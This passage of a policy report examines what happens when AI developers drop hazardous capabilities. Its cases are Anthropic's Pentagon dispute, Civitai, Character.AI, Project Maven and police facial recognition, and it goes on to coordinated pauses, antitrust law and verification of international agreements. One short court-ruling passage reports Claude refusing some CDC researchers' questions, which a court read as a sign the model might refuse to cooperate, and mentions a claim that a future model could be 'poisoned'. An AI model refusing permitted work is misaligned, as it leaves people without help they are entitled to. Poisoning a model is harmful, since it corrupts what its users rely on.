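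The replacements came on different terms. OpenAI's contracts prohibit the two uses that Anthropic excluded, mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, as well as high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the wording that OpenAI published in February permitted all lawful purposes. It prohibited the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI added firmer wording on the surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff, which should give it a better view of how the Pentagon uses them than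 Anthropic had.

Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer. OpenAI could fairly reply that a contract with weaker wording and better monitoring may prevent more misuse than one with stronger wording and worse monitoring. Without the full contracts, outsiders can't tell which company's terms would restrain the Pentagon more.

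xAI accepted more. Axios reported in February, a few days before Anthropic's deadline, that xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok models in classified systems for all lawful purposes. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with a larger group of companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, for "lawful operational use".

So some replacements are probably more hazardous than others, depending on the supplier. If the Pentagon wanted to use AI for one of the refused purposes, it could give the work to a company whose terms allowed it.

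### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, which is small for a company that took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The losses bundled with it could have been far larger. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least 20 times the agreement's average yearly value.

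These are forecasts by a company that had to prove serious harm to win its case, though the government offered no evidence against them. An injunction also suspended most of the measures from 26 March, so the full loss could not occur. According to the order, one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract did switch from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

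Anthropic may have gained other customers from the publicity. On 28 February, the day after the break, Claude passed ChatGPT to top Apple's US chart of free apps, according to an article on LightSource. But free downloads bring in little money. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, though demand for its coding tools could account for all of that growth. The government argued in court that the company's rising valuation showed it had not been harmed. Judge Rita Lin replied that this reflected her injunction.

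Anthropic also kept some government business, selling its most hazardous capability to one part of the government while another was removing its ordinary models. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos in April. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that by December Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud.

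A developer that sells to governments should include the risk of retaliation in its estimate of bundled losses. If Developer A saw a 10% chance each year of losing $1 billion in sales to retaliation, at a 50% margin, its net cost of stopping would rise by $50 million, to $250 million.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had not given it a chance to respond first, and had misused a law about sabotage by adversaries. The government first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation, then dropped this and argued that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier,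 so the ruling did not entitle Anthropic to the work.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one against Anthropic under the other law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority held it requires no hostile intent. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, whereas Lin thought the reason was Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon.

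The two courts also interpreted one incident differently. Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court treated this as evidence that the model might refuse to cooperate in an operation. Lin had noted that the researchers were using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting appeals judge would have required malicious intent under both laws.

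On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures.

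If the appeals ruling stands, it will make use bans riskier for every company that sells to the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill would now count as a supply-chain risk. An AI developer could reasonably worry that any restriction it writes into a contract would lead to the same designation. The ruling may therefore affect leakage mainly by discouraging the remaining suppliers from restricting hazardous uses.

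### Did the refused uses move too?

The contract moved to other developers, but this does not prove that any of them supplied AI for the two refused uses. Most of Claude's work for the Pentagon was probably something else, such as analysing documents or writing software, and a rival could take over those sales without supplying the hazardous uses.

A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement. That is hard to reconcile with the effort the Pentagon put into removing the two restrictions, although it may have objected only to a supplier setting rules for the military. There appears to be no public evidence that the Pentagon has used any company's model for either purpose, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because much of the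 relevant work is secret.

The leakage rate is therefore unknown, and may be undefined. If the Pentagon obeyed its contract and would never have used Claude for these purposes under any terms, Anthropic's refusal reduced nothing, and the rate would have a denominator of zero. If it would have used Claude to track a million Americans and now uses Grok to track the same million, leakage is 100%. The public record is consistent with both possibilities.

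It is easier to estimate what would have happened to the contract without the dispute. GenAI.mil had opened in December with Google's Gemini, and in January Hegseth had told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Rivals would have gained some of Anthropic's military work even if Anthropic had agreed to that clause. But the Pentagon would probably have kept using Claude on the government's classified networks in 2026, because Claude was the first advanced model there and Hegseth himself praised its "exquisite capabilities".

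### Civitai and models of real people

Civitai is a site where people share image models, many of them small add-on files that teach a general image generator to draw one subject, sometimes a real person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Someone with a good home computer could make a new one in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs.

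In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. Its card processor was about to cut it off because of the sexual content on the site, and Civitai said it needed the ban to continue talks with other payment companies. It gave users a short time before it removed the files, and a group of them used that time to organise a mass copying effort on the chat service Discord.

404 Media, a technology news site, reported in July that copies of more than 5,000 of the removed models were on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models. The copies had appeared within about two months and were free to download. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent, but whether a model of a real person breaks such a rule depends partly on how people use it. Hugging Face does not appear to have published how many copies it removed, how quickly, or how often people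 had downloaded them by then. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether Hugging Face became a lasting or temporary replacement.

Dividing 5,000 by 35,000 gives 14%, which would not measure leakage even if both counts covered the same set of models, because some models are far more popular than others. If users copied the most popular seventh, most of the downloads may have continued. If they copied models at random, and few people could find the files on the new site, hardly any may have continued.

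Even downloads are a poor measure of harm. One person may use a downloaded file to put an actor into a harmless film poster, and another may use one to make hundreds of sexual images of a former colleague. People who had downloaded a model before May could keep using it, so the ban reduced hazardous use by less than the number of deleted files suggests. On the other hand, Civitai had let people without suitable hardware generate images on its computers, and some of them probably gave up when they had to run the model themselves.

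To estimate leakage properly, a regulator would need the number of abusive images people made each month with each site's models, before and after the ban. A victims' helpline might have records closer to that count than either site does, since victims can report the harm whichever model caused it.

Civitai also didn't stop completely. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2026 that deepfake requests from before the ban were still on the site, along with some of the files users made to fulfil them. And Civitai might well have acted without the card companies. Four days before the ban, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones. The card companies probably brought the decision forward, but it is hard to say by how much.

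### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI runs chatbots that play invented characters. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, in which they could talk with a character about anything for as long as they liked. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then ended their access by 25 November. They could still make videos and interactive stories with its characters. Parents had sued the company over teenagers' suicides and other harm, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating companion chatbots, and two senators had just proposed a national ban on providing such chatbots to minors.

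The stop applied to only one group of customers and probably didn't cost Character.AI much. The company said that fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users had told it they were under 18. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TechCrunch that earlier restrictions had driven away much of its teenage audience and that he expected to lose more.

No one appears to have published data on where the teenagers went. The closest evidence is a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers, which found that 59% used ChatGPT, 23% used Gemini, 20% used Meta AI and 9% used Character.AI. Pew ran the survey in September and early October, before the ban, so its results cover the chatbots teenagers were already using, not the ones they switched to. Many of Character.AI's teenage users probably already had another chatbot on their phones and could have switched the same day.

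The effect on harm depends on which chatbots the teenagers switched to. Suppose half their hours moved to general assistants that were half as hazardous per hour, a quarter moved to small companion apps that were twice as hazardous, and the rest disappeared. Harm would fall by 25%, because (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 2) = 0.75. If half the hours moved to the companion apps and a quarter to the general assistants, harm would rise by 12.5%. Total leakage is 75% in both cases, so asking teenagers only whether they had switched would not reveal the difference.

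Some teenagers presumably stayed by claiming to be adults. Character.AI introduced age checks to catch them, but it can't fully tell how many it missed. If many stayed, stopping reduced teenagers' use by less than the company's figures for under-18 accounts suggest.

A major rival later moved in the same direction. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. This could count as negative leakage if Character.AI's example persuaded Meta. But Meta was under its own pressure, including from an August 2025 Reuters investigation into internal rules that had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and it might have done the same without Character.AI.

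### Google and Project Maven

In June 2018, Google told employees that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-footage programme that its staff had protested against, when the contract expired the following March. The Pentagon therefore had about nine months to find a replacement while Google kept working.

Google stopped supplying the AI for the project, but its exit was less complete than the protesters may have expected. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that a company Google didn't name would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service.

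Palantir, a data analysis company with many military customers, had taken over the work by December 2019, according to Business Insider. The programme then grew. Google's initial contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, whereas Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024, and the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion a year later. Little of that growth could be leakage, because the Pentagon had wanted to expand Maven from the start, and image recognition improved so much after 2018 that the Pentagon would surely have bought more from any supplier. Google's managers had expected the work to grow, according to emails that reporters obtained in 2018.

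Google's exit may have delayed the programme by some months, but no public figures show how many. Google later took back part of the market it had left to others. It dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and that December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's model.

### Police facial recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew from police facial recognition within four days of each other, but on very different terms. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition altogether. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police departments and would not do so until a national law governed it.

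Rivals had little police business to take over from Amazon or Microsoft. Specialist firms such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI already supplied many police departments, while Amazon had only a few publicly known police customers. Microsoft, by its own account, gave up only future sales, so its leakage rate, as with the Pentagon's refused uses, would depend entirely on sales it might have made.

Counting all of Clearview's growth after the three withdrawals as leakage would be an overestimate, because the company was already growing fast and sold a different product. Clearview said in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its software, a number it had reached in about a year. By late 2021 it claimed over 3,100. Its product included a database of billions of photos from the internet, and none of the three companies that withdrew offered one.

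The withdrawals may have had more effect on politics than on supply. Boston and Portland, Oregon, banned city use of facial recognition later in 2020. But San Francisco had already done so in 2019, and the protests gave other cities a reason to act regardless of what the companies did.

IBM's promise also left room for related work. The Verge reported in 2023 that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics system for the British government, which would include face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment. To prevent such a contract, a regulator would have had to define the capability more precisely than "general purpose" does.

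### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Each of these companies stopped when lawsuits, protests, new laws or customers' demands were already changing the market. Those pressures also affected their rivals, so a simple comparison of rivals before and after the stop can't separate the effect of the stop from the effects of those pressures.

A better method is to compare the hazardous product with a similar one that the developer kept selling. In the earlier example, hazardous use of rivals' models rises from 60 units to 88 after Developer A drops 40. Suppose use of the rivals' ordinary security tools rises by 20% over the same period. If hazardous use would have grown at the same rate, it would have reached 72 units anyway, and the stop caused only 16 of the extra 28. If Developer A's own hazardous use would also have grown by 20%, to 48 units, leakage is 16/48, or about 33%, compared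 with 70% under the simple comparison.

This method, which economists call *difference-in-differences*, works only if the two products would have grown at similar rates without the stop. A regulator can check whether they did in the months before it. The method also fails if the stop affects the comparison product. For example, if a bank moves all its security work to a rival because Developer A has dropped one tool, sales of the rival's ordinary tools rise too. The regulator would mistake this for normal growth and underestimate the leakage.

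Staggering the stop can also help. If a developer stops in one country first, or removes the capability from small customers some months before large ones, the customers who have lost it can be compared with those who still have it. A regulator planning a stop could ask for a staggered one, though this would leave the capability on sale a little longer. Either way, the regulator should collect data on rivals for at least several months beforehand, which nobody seems to have done in any of the five cases.

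### Speed and extent of replacement

| Case | How fast rivals could replace it | How much moved |
|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition, 2020 | Immediately, since specialist firms already served most of the market | Probably little, because the three companies had few police sales |
| Character.AI, 2025 | The same day, for teenagers who already used another chatbot | Unknown |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Hours for a new agreement, about seven months for classified work | Nearly all the classified work was due to move; the refused uses are unknown |
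| Civitai, 2025 | About two months | At least 5,000 models; the amount of abuse is unknown |
| Project Maven, 2018 | At most 18 months from the announcement | The whole programme continued and later grew |

Replacement was fastest where rivals already had a comparable product, which is consistent with the estimates in the previous section. It took longest in secret military work, where customers have the most money but the most demanding approval process. Developer A's customers would probably fall between Character.AI's customers and the Pentagon. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is too short to add to these cases.

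We can't calculate an average leakage rate from the table, partly because it includes only cases that made the news. Journalists are more likely to cover a stop when a famous company makes it, when staff or customers protest, or when a rival steps in within hours. They don't cover a small developer that quietly drops a tool nobody replaces. This bias probably makes replacement look faster and more complete than it usually is. But companies also like to announce stops that require them to give up very little, such as Microsoft's promise not to start selling to the police. These can make leakage look low because there was nothing for rivals to replace.

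All five stops also left the underlying research intact. They covered certain uses, certain customers or files on one site, so they provide very little evidence about what happens when a developer closes a laboratory. A regulator could build a fairer sample by picking discontinued features at random from the change logs of developers' usage policies and product pages, then tracing what each feature's users did next. Many of these cases would be dull, but including them would make the sample more representative.

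## Keeping the capability from moving

Other suppliers took over the work when Google left Project Maven and when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. A regulator who expects this to happen after Developer A stops can restrict its rivals too, or make it harder for customers, staff and know-how to move to them.

### A rule that covers most of the market

In the running example, Developer A accounts for 40 of the 100 units of hazardous use, and each unit does 1.5 times as much harm on its rivals' systems. If Developer A alone drops the capability, total harm rises from 130 points to 132.

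Suppose instead that a common rule makes Developer A and most of its rivals drop the capability. These *covered developers* account for 90 of the 100 units. The *uncovered developers*, which the rule doesn't reach, account for the other 10 and grow to 30 by picking up some of the lost customers. Leakage is 20/90, or 22%, and harm falls from 130 points to 45 (30 × 1.5).

The common rule does better partly because it leaves customers fewer suppliers to switch to. It also removes 50 units of use at rivals that were already more hazardous than Developer A. But the result depends on how far the developers not covered by the rule can expand.

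| Uncovered use after the rule | Leakage rate | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0% | 15 points |
| 30 units | 22% | 45 points |
| 50 units | 44% | 75 points |
| 70 units | 67% | 105 points |
| 87 units | 86% | About 130 points |
| 100 units | 100% | 150 points |

The rule reduces harm unless the uncovered developers grow to almost nine times their original size. That would be very difficult if each had to train its own model, but much easier for companies hosting an open-weight model that already had the capability, because they would only need to rent more machines.

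Uncovered developers may also be more dangerous than the average rival, since a company that wants to avoid safety rules has a reason to operate where there are none. If they cause 3 points of harm per unit, total harm falls from 145 points to 90, but it would exceed its starting level if they grew beyond about 48 units. A regulator should therefore find out who the last 10% are before treating 90% coverage as a success.

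### Closing each route

The simplest way to stop customers from switching to a foreign seller is to regulate the sale, wherever the seller is based. The EU's AI Act does this for companies that sell in Europe. If a country banned only its own developers from selling attack tools, foreign developers would take their customers. Under a rule that covered every sale in the country, foreign developers would also have to drop the tools or leave that market. Charges on the carbon in imports work similarly, and they reduced leakage in the climate models.

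Such a rule can't protect customers in other countries, and it works poorly when there is no seller. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download its models' weights and run them on their own computers.

If one supplier refuses to provide a capability, a large buyer can give the contract to another. A government that wants the capability to end should therefore put the same exclusion in every supplier's contract, so that suppliers gain nothing by offering weaker restrictions. This fails if the government itself wants the capability, as the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" suggests it might.

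Shared suppliers can reach developers that a regulator has never heard of. A cloud company could refuse to host a model that fails an agreed test, much as card companies put pressure on Civitai. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report training runs that could produce models useful for cyberattacks. But a cloud company usually knows how many machines a customer rents and knows much less about what the customer's model can do. The largest developers also have their own data centres, and small models run on home computers. Amazon and Google also have a conflict of interest, since they sell computing power to developers they compete with.

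Staff are harder to keep from moving to rivals. Most leading American developers are based in California, which doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Trade-secret law can stop a researcher from taking documents, but she still leaves with what she has learned. Developer A could move its attack team to defensive work, which would at least give them a reason to stay. A common rule also helps, because the rivals it covers can no longer offer them the same kind of work.

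To stop rivals from developing the capability themselves, the rule has to restrict research as well as sales. Repeated testing would then have to cover every developer's new models, including those used only internally.

No remedy can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Sites can delete their copies and cloud companies can refuse to run them, which will stop some casual users but not determined ones, who will keep their files. A rule on open-weight models therefore has to make developers pass a test before they publish the weights. If a model with the capability is already public, a regulator should assume that the rule will never cover its use and put more effort into defence, such as repairing the software flaws that the model can find.

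### Pledges that wait for others

A developer can promise to stop once enough of its rivals have made the same promise. In its June 2026 essay on AI that improves itself, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) contrasts this with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

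Developer A's pledge could take effect when companies with 90 of the 100 units have signed. Until then, Developer A would lose nothing by signing. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could enter into force only after at least 11 parties with two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of those chemicals had joined. It also put countries that refused to join at a disadvantage by restricting trade in the chemicals with them.

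A conditional pledge does not bind a company that prefers to stay out and take the signatories' customers. It can also lapse if one signatory leaves and the share drops below 90%. Market-access rules would help with both problems, because a company that refused to sign or later left could lose customers in the countries that had adopted the limit.

### When joint restraint holds

Developers might also restrain themselves without a binding rule, if each expects the others to retaliate against cheating. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking developers that can each change speed at any time, from a pause to full speed. Safety improves independently at a steady pace, slower than full-speed development. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, is possible only when at least one developer's capability exceeds what current safety work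 can handle. A developer earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's models improve.

As an invented example, suppose that full-speed development raises a developer's profits by 50% a year, while full-speed development by its rival lowers them by 40% a year. Suppose also that safety advances at half the pace of full-speed development. If both developers slow to that pace, each gives up half of the 10-point difference, or 5 points of annual growth. Joint restraint is then worthwhile if racing would carry a disaster risk of more than 5% a year.

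A developer that slows alone gives up much more. Its rival continues at full speed, so it loses half of 50 points, or 25 points of annual growth. The possible outcomes are therefore as follows:

- If the risk is below 5% a year, the developers can't sustain joint restraint.
- If it is between 5% and 25%, they could settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects the other to do.
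- If it is above 25%, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a developer would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not.

Faster safety work makes restraint easier, because the developers have less growth to give up. If safety improved at 80% of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 2% and 10%. Starting early also helps, because if capabilities are already far beyond what safety work can handle, waiting for it to catch up may require a bigger sacrifice than either developer will accept.

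The model includes only the risk to the developers' own profits, which is a serious limitation for a capability like Developer A's. An attack tool mostly harms hospitals, banks and other third parties. The annual risk to the public could be large while the risk to the developers stayed below the 5% threshold, in which case they would keep selling. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if developers took losses to society into account. Strict liability would encourage this by making them pay for more of the harm.

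### How long cheating stays hidden

Between the two thresholds, the threat of a renewed race can keep both developers at the safe pace. If either speeds up, the other races from then on. But a developer can respond only if it can see that the other has sped up, and companies often use models internally for some time before releasing them.

Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their analysis. A developer that cheats trains a stronger model in secret, and its rival discovers this only when the model goes on sale. The rival then starts racing but needs just as long to release its own stronger model, so the cheater has the better product in the meantime.

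Suppose that in the invented example the disaster risk from racing is 10% a year and the developers discount future profits at 20% a year. Keeping to the safe pace is then worth about 6.7 years of current profits. A developer that cheats earns one year's worth of current profits for each year it has the advantage, plus five years' worth after the rival responds. Cheating is therefore more profitable if the rival takes longer than about 20 months to respond. If the risk is only 6% a year, that threshold falls to about four months.

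If outsiders can see internal models, the rival can respond much sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator inside each company, such as METR, could provide this information. For a single capability, the evaluator could run an agreed test on every internal model and tell the other companies only whether the model passed. Publishing how it passed could help rivals develop the capability. But if the risk to profits is below the first threshold, the developers would race however quickly they could detect cheating.

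### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree with each other to drop a product could be breaking competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. They treat others as illegal *per se*, which means companies can't defend the agreement by pointing to its benefits. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se.

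Alaga and Schuett's coordinated-pausing scheme shows why the form of an agreement matters. Under the scheme, when one developer halts a model that failed a test, the others also pause work on similar models until they meet agreed safety thresholds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* assesses four versions of it.

| Version | What developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
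| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and pauses if the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Uncertain, because one company's failure still limits another's output, but objective tests could support a rule-of-reason defence |
| Formal agreement | They contract with one another to test, notify and pause | High, because a court may treat the contract as illegal per se |
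| Legal requirement | Each obeys a law that requires the pause | None from obeying the law |

Felstead points out that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also help prove that the companies had an agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring antitrust cases even if the federal government approves of the agreement, and companies that lose can owe triple damages.

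An agreement to drop one capability would leave the companies competing on everything else, so it should harm competition less than a general pause. But it would still be an agreement not to sell something, and a court that applied the per se rule wouldn't consider how small the restriction was.

Some lawyers are more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law already protects agreements to prevent catastrophic risks. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which can allow a restriction that serves a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers weakened their position by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence.

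AI developers should also agree on minimum safeguards and leave each company free to exceed them. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

### Remedies short of a general exemption

The most limited remedy is to ask the Justice Department in advance how it would respond to a particular agreement, but Just Security notes that such reviews often take months. The department and the Federal Trade Commission could also publish general guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, with comments due by 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). Guidance would reassure companies, but it wouldn't prevent private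 lawsuits, and a new administration could change it.

Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research from antitrust law's per se rule and can limit damages to actual losses if the companies notify the government. The act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products, so *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* proposes a narrow exception for temporary safety pauses that outsiders can review. Unless the exception allowed renewals, it would suit a pause better than a permanent stop.

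The Law Reform Institute has drafted another proposal, modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law. The draft would create a similar exemption for information and assistance that help reduce the risks of advanced AI models. The exemption would let Developer A warn a rival that a model can write attack programs, but it is less clear whether it would let the two companies agree to stop selling such models.

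A law requiring every developer to drop the capability would avoid most of these difficulties. The companies wouldn't need to agree on anything, and a developer that refused would face a penalty. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

Companies have asked for more freedom to coordinate. Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The narrow waiver could let developers compare test results, while the broad exemption could let the market leaders decide together how quickly to compete.

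The case against a general exemption is strong. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because regulation can keep out new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, who objected to a few large companies writing the rules while protected by an antitrust waiver. Gomez competes with those companies, but his concern is reasonable. Under a broad exemption, two developers could each give up a product the other sells, call both products hazardous, and divide the market between them.

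Opponents also say that companies don't need an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, didn't think the company needed one to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. They are probably right about sharing information on threats and test methods. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the government's 2014 policy on sharing cybersecurity information doesn't necessarily settle whether developers can coordinate on capabilities, output or release dates. The legality of a joint decision to drop a capability is therefore uncertain. A narrow exception for a named capability, with public terms and an expiry date, would address that uncertainty without excusing other agreements.

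### What the 2026 proposals would bind

None of the main joint proposals of 2026 would make a rival drop a particular capability.

According to Fudenberg and Koh, the "Pacing the Frontier" petition asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. Many people who build AI models evidently want a way to coordinate, but their signatures don't commit their employers to anything.

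Amodei's proposal has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the evaluators' access as similar to an employee's, covering internal systems, training and safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to the first step. It could expose cheating sooner, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators can warn a company without having the power to stop it. The second step could bind rivals if they signed an enforceable agreement, but such an agreement raises the antitrust problem. Even then, the proposal concerns the general pace of development, so a company could comply with it and keep selling attack tools.

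The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, has wider participation. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These terms deal with how a company supervises its work and don't commit it to ending any of it. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable.

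The evaluators and auditors could still be useful for a narrower agreement. The signatories would have to name the capability, choose a test and a passing score, and decide what happens to a company that fails. If added to the accord, these terms would probably cover most of the American market for the most advanced models, but they would leave out foreign developers and smaller American ones.

### Agreements between countries

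Market-access rules can't constrain a foreign developer that sells only at home, so covering every developer would require governments to agree. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, describes what such an agreement might involve. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

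Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the 1987 agreement that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites, though missiles are much easier to count than copies of a model.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by Gan, models how long such a pause could last. Each country would gain from a mutual pause but would gain more by secretly advancing. The other country can deter this only if it can discover the cheating and restart its own programme in time. Gan calls the time available the *response window*.

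In the paper's main example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. If the rival catches it in time, the rival restarts and both get the racing payoff. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught, p, satisfies

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

Deterrence requires p, the chance of discovering cheating within the response window, to be at least 32%. At the start of the pause, that window is 12 months, the time the country that is behind would need to catch up in secret. Inspectors who took 31 months on average to discover cheating would have a 32% chance of discovering it within 12 months, so they could provide enough deterrence.

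The window shrinks because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can progress faster. The window is 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors have to work faster to maintain the same chance of detection, which costs more. After two years, each country would have to spend 1.8 on monitoring to protect a gain of 1.5 from cooperating.

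On these figures, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Several changes would alter that date:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do equally good safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| The countries are equally capable, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
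| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never becomes worthwhile |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. The finding that the window shrinks depends less on those choices, as long as computing power keeps growing. An agreement meant to last for years, such as Plan A, would therefore need increasingly fast inspections or a limit on new computing power.

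Deterrence can also fail, and with a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That may be acceptable if governments weigh the risks as the model assumes, but not if one is reckless or badly misjudges its chances.

Gan's model covers AI progress in general, and a treaty on one capability would be harder to verify in some ways. Inspectors who count chips can detect a large training run, but a small team could improve an attack tool while appearing to do ordinary coding research. Inspectors would therefore have to test the models. Governments may refuse, because the tests could reveal secrets about their own cyber operations or defences. But each country would have to give up much less under a narrow treaty.

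### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to any of these limits is that China would ignore them and overtake the United States. Amodei partly shares this concern. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that he considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

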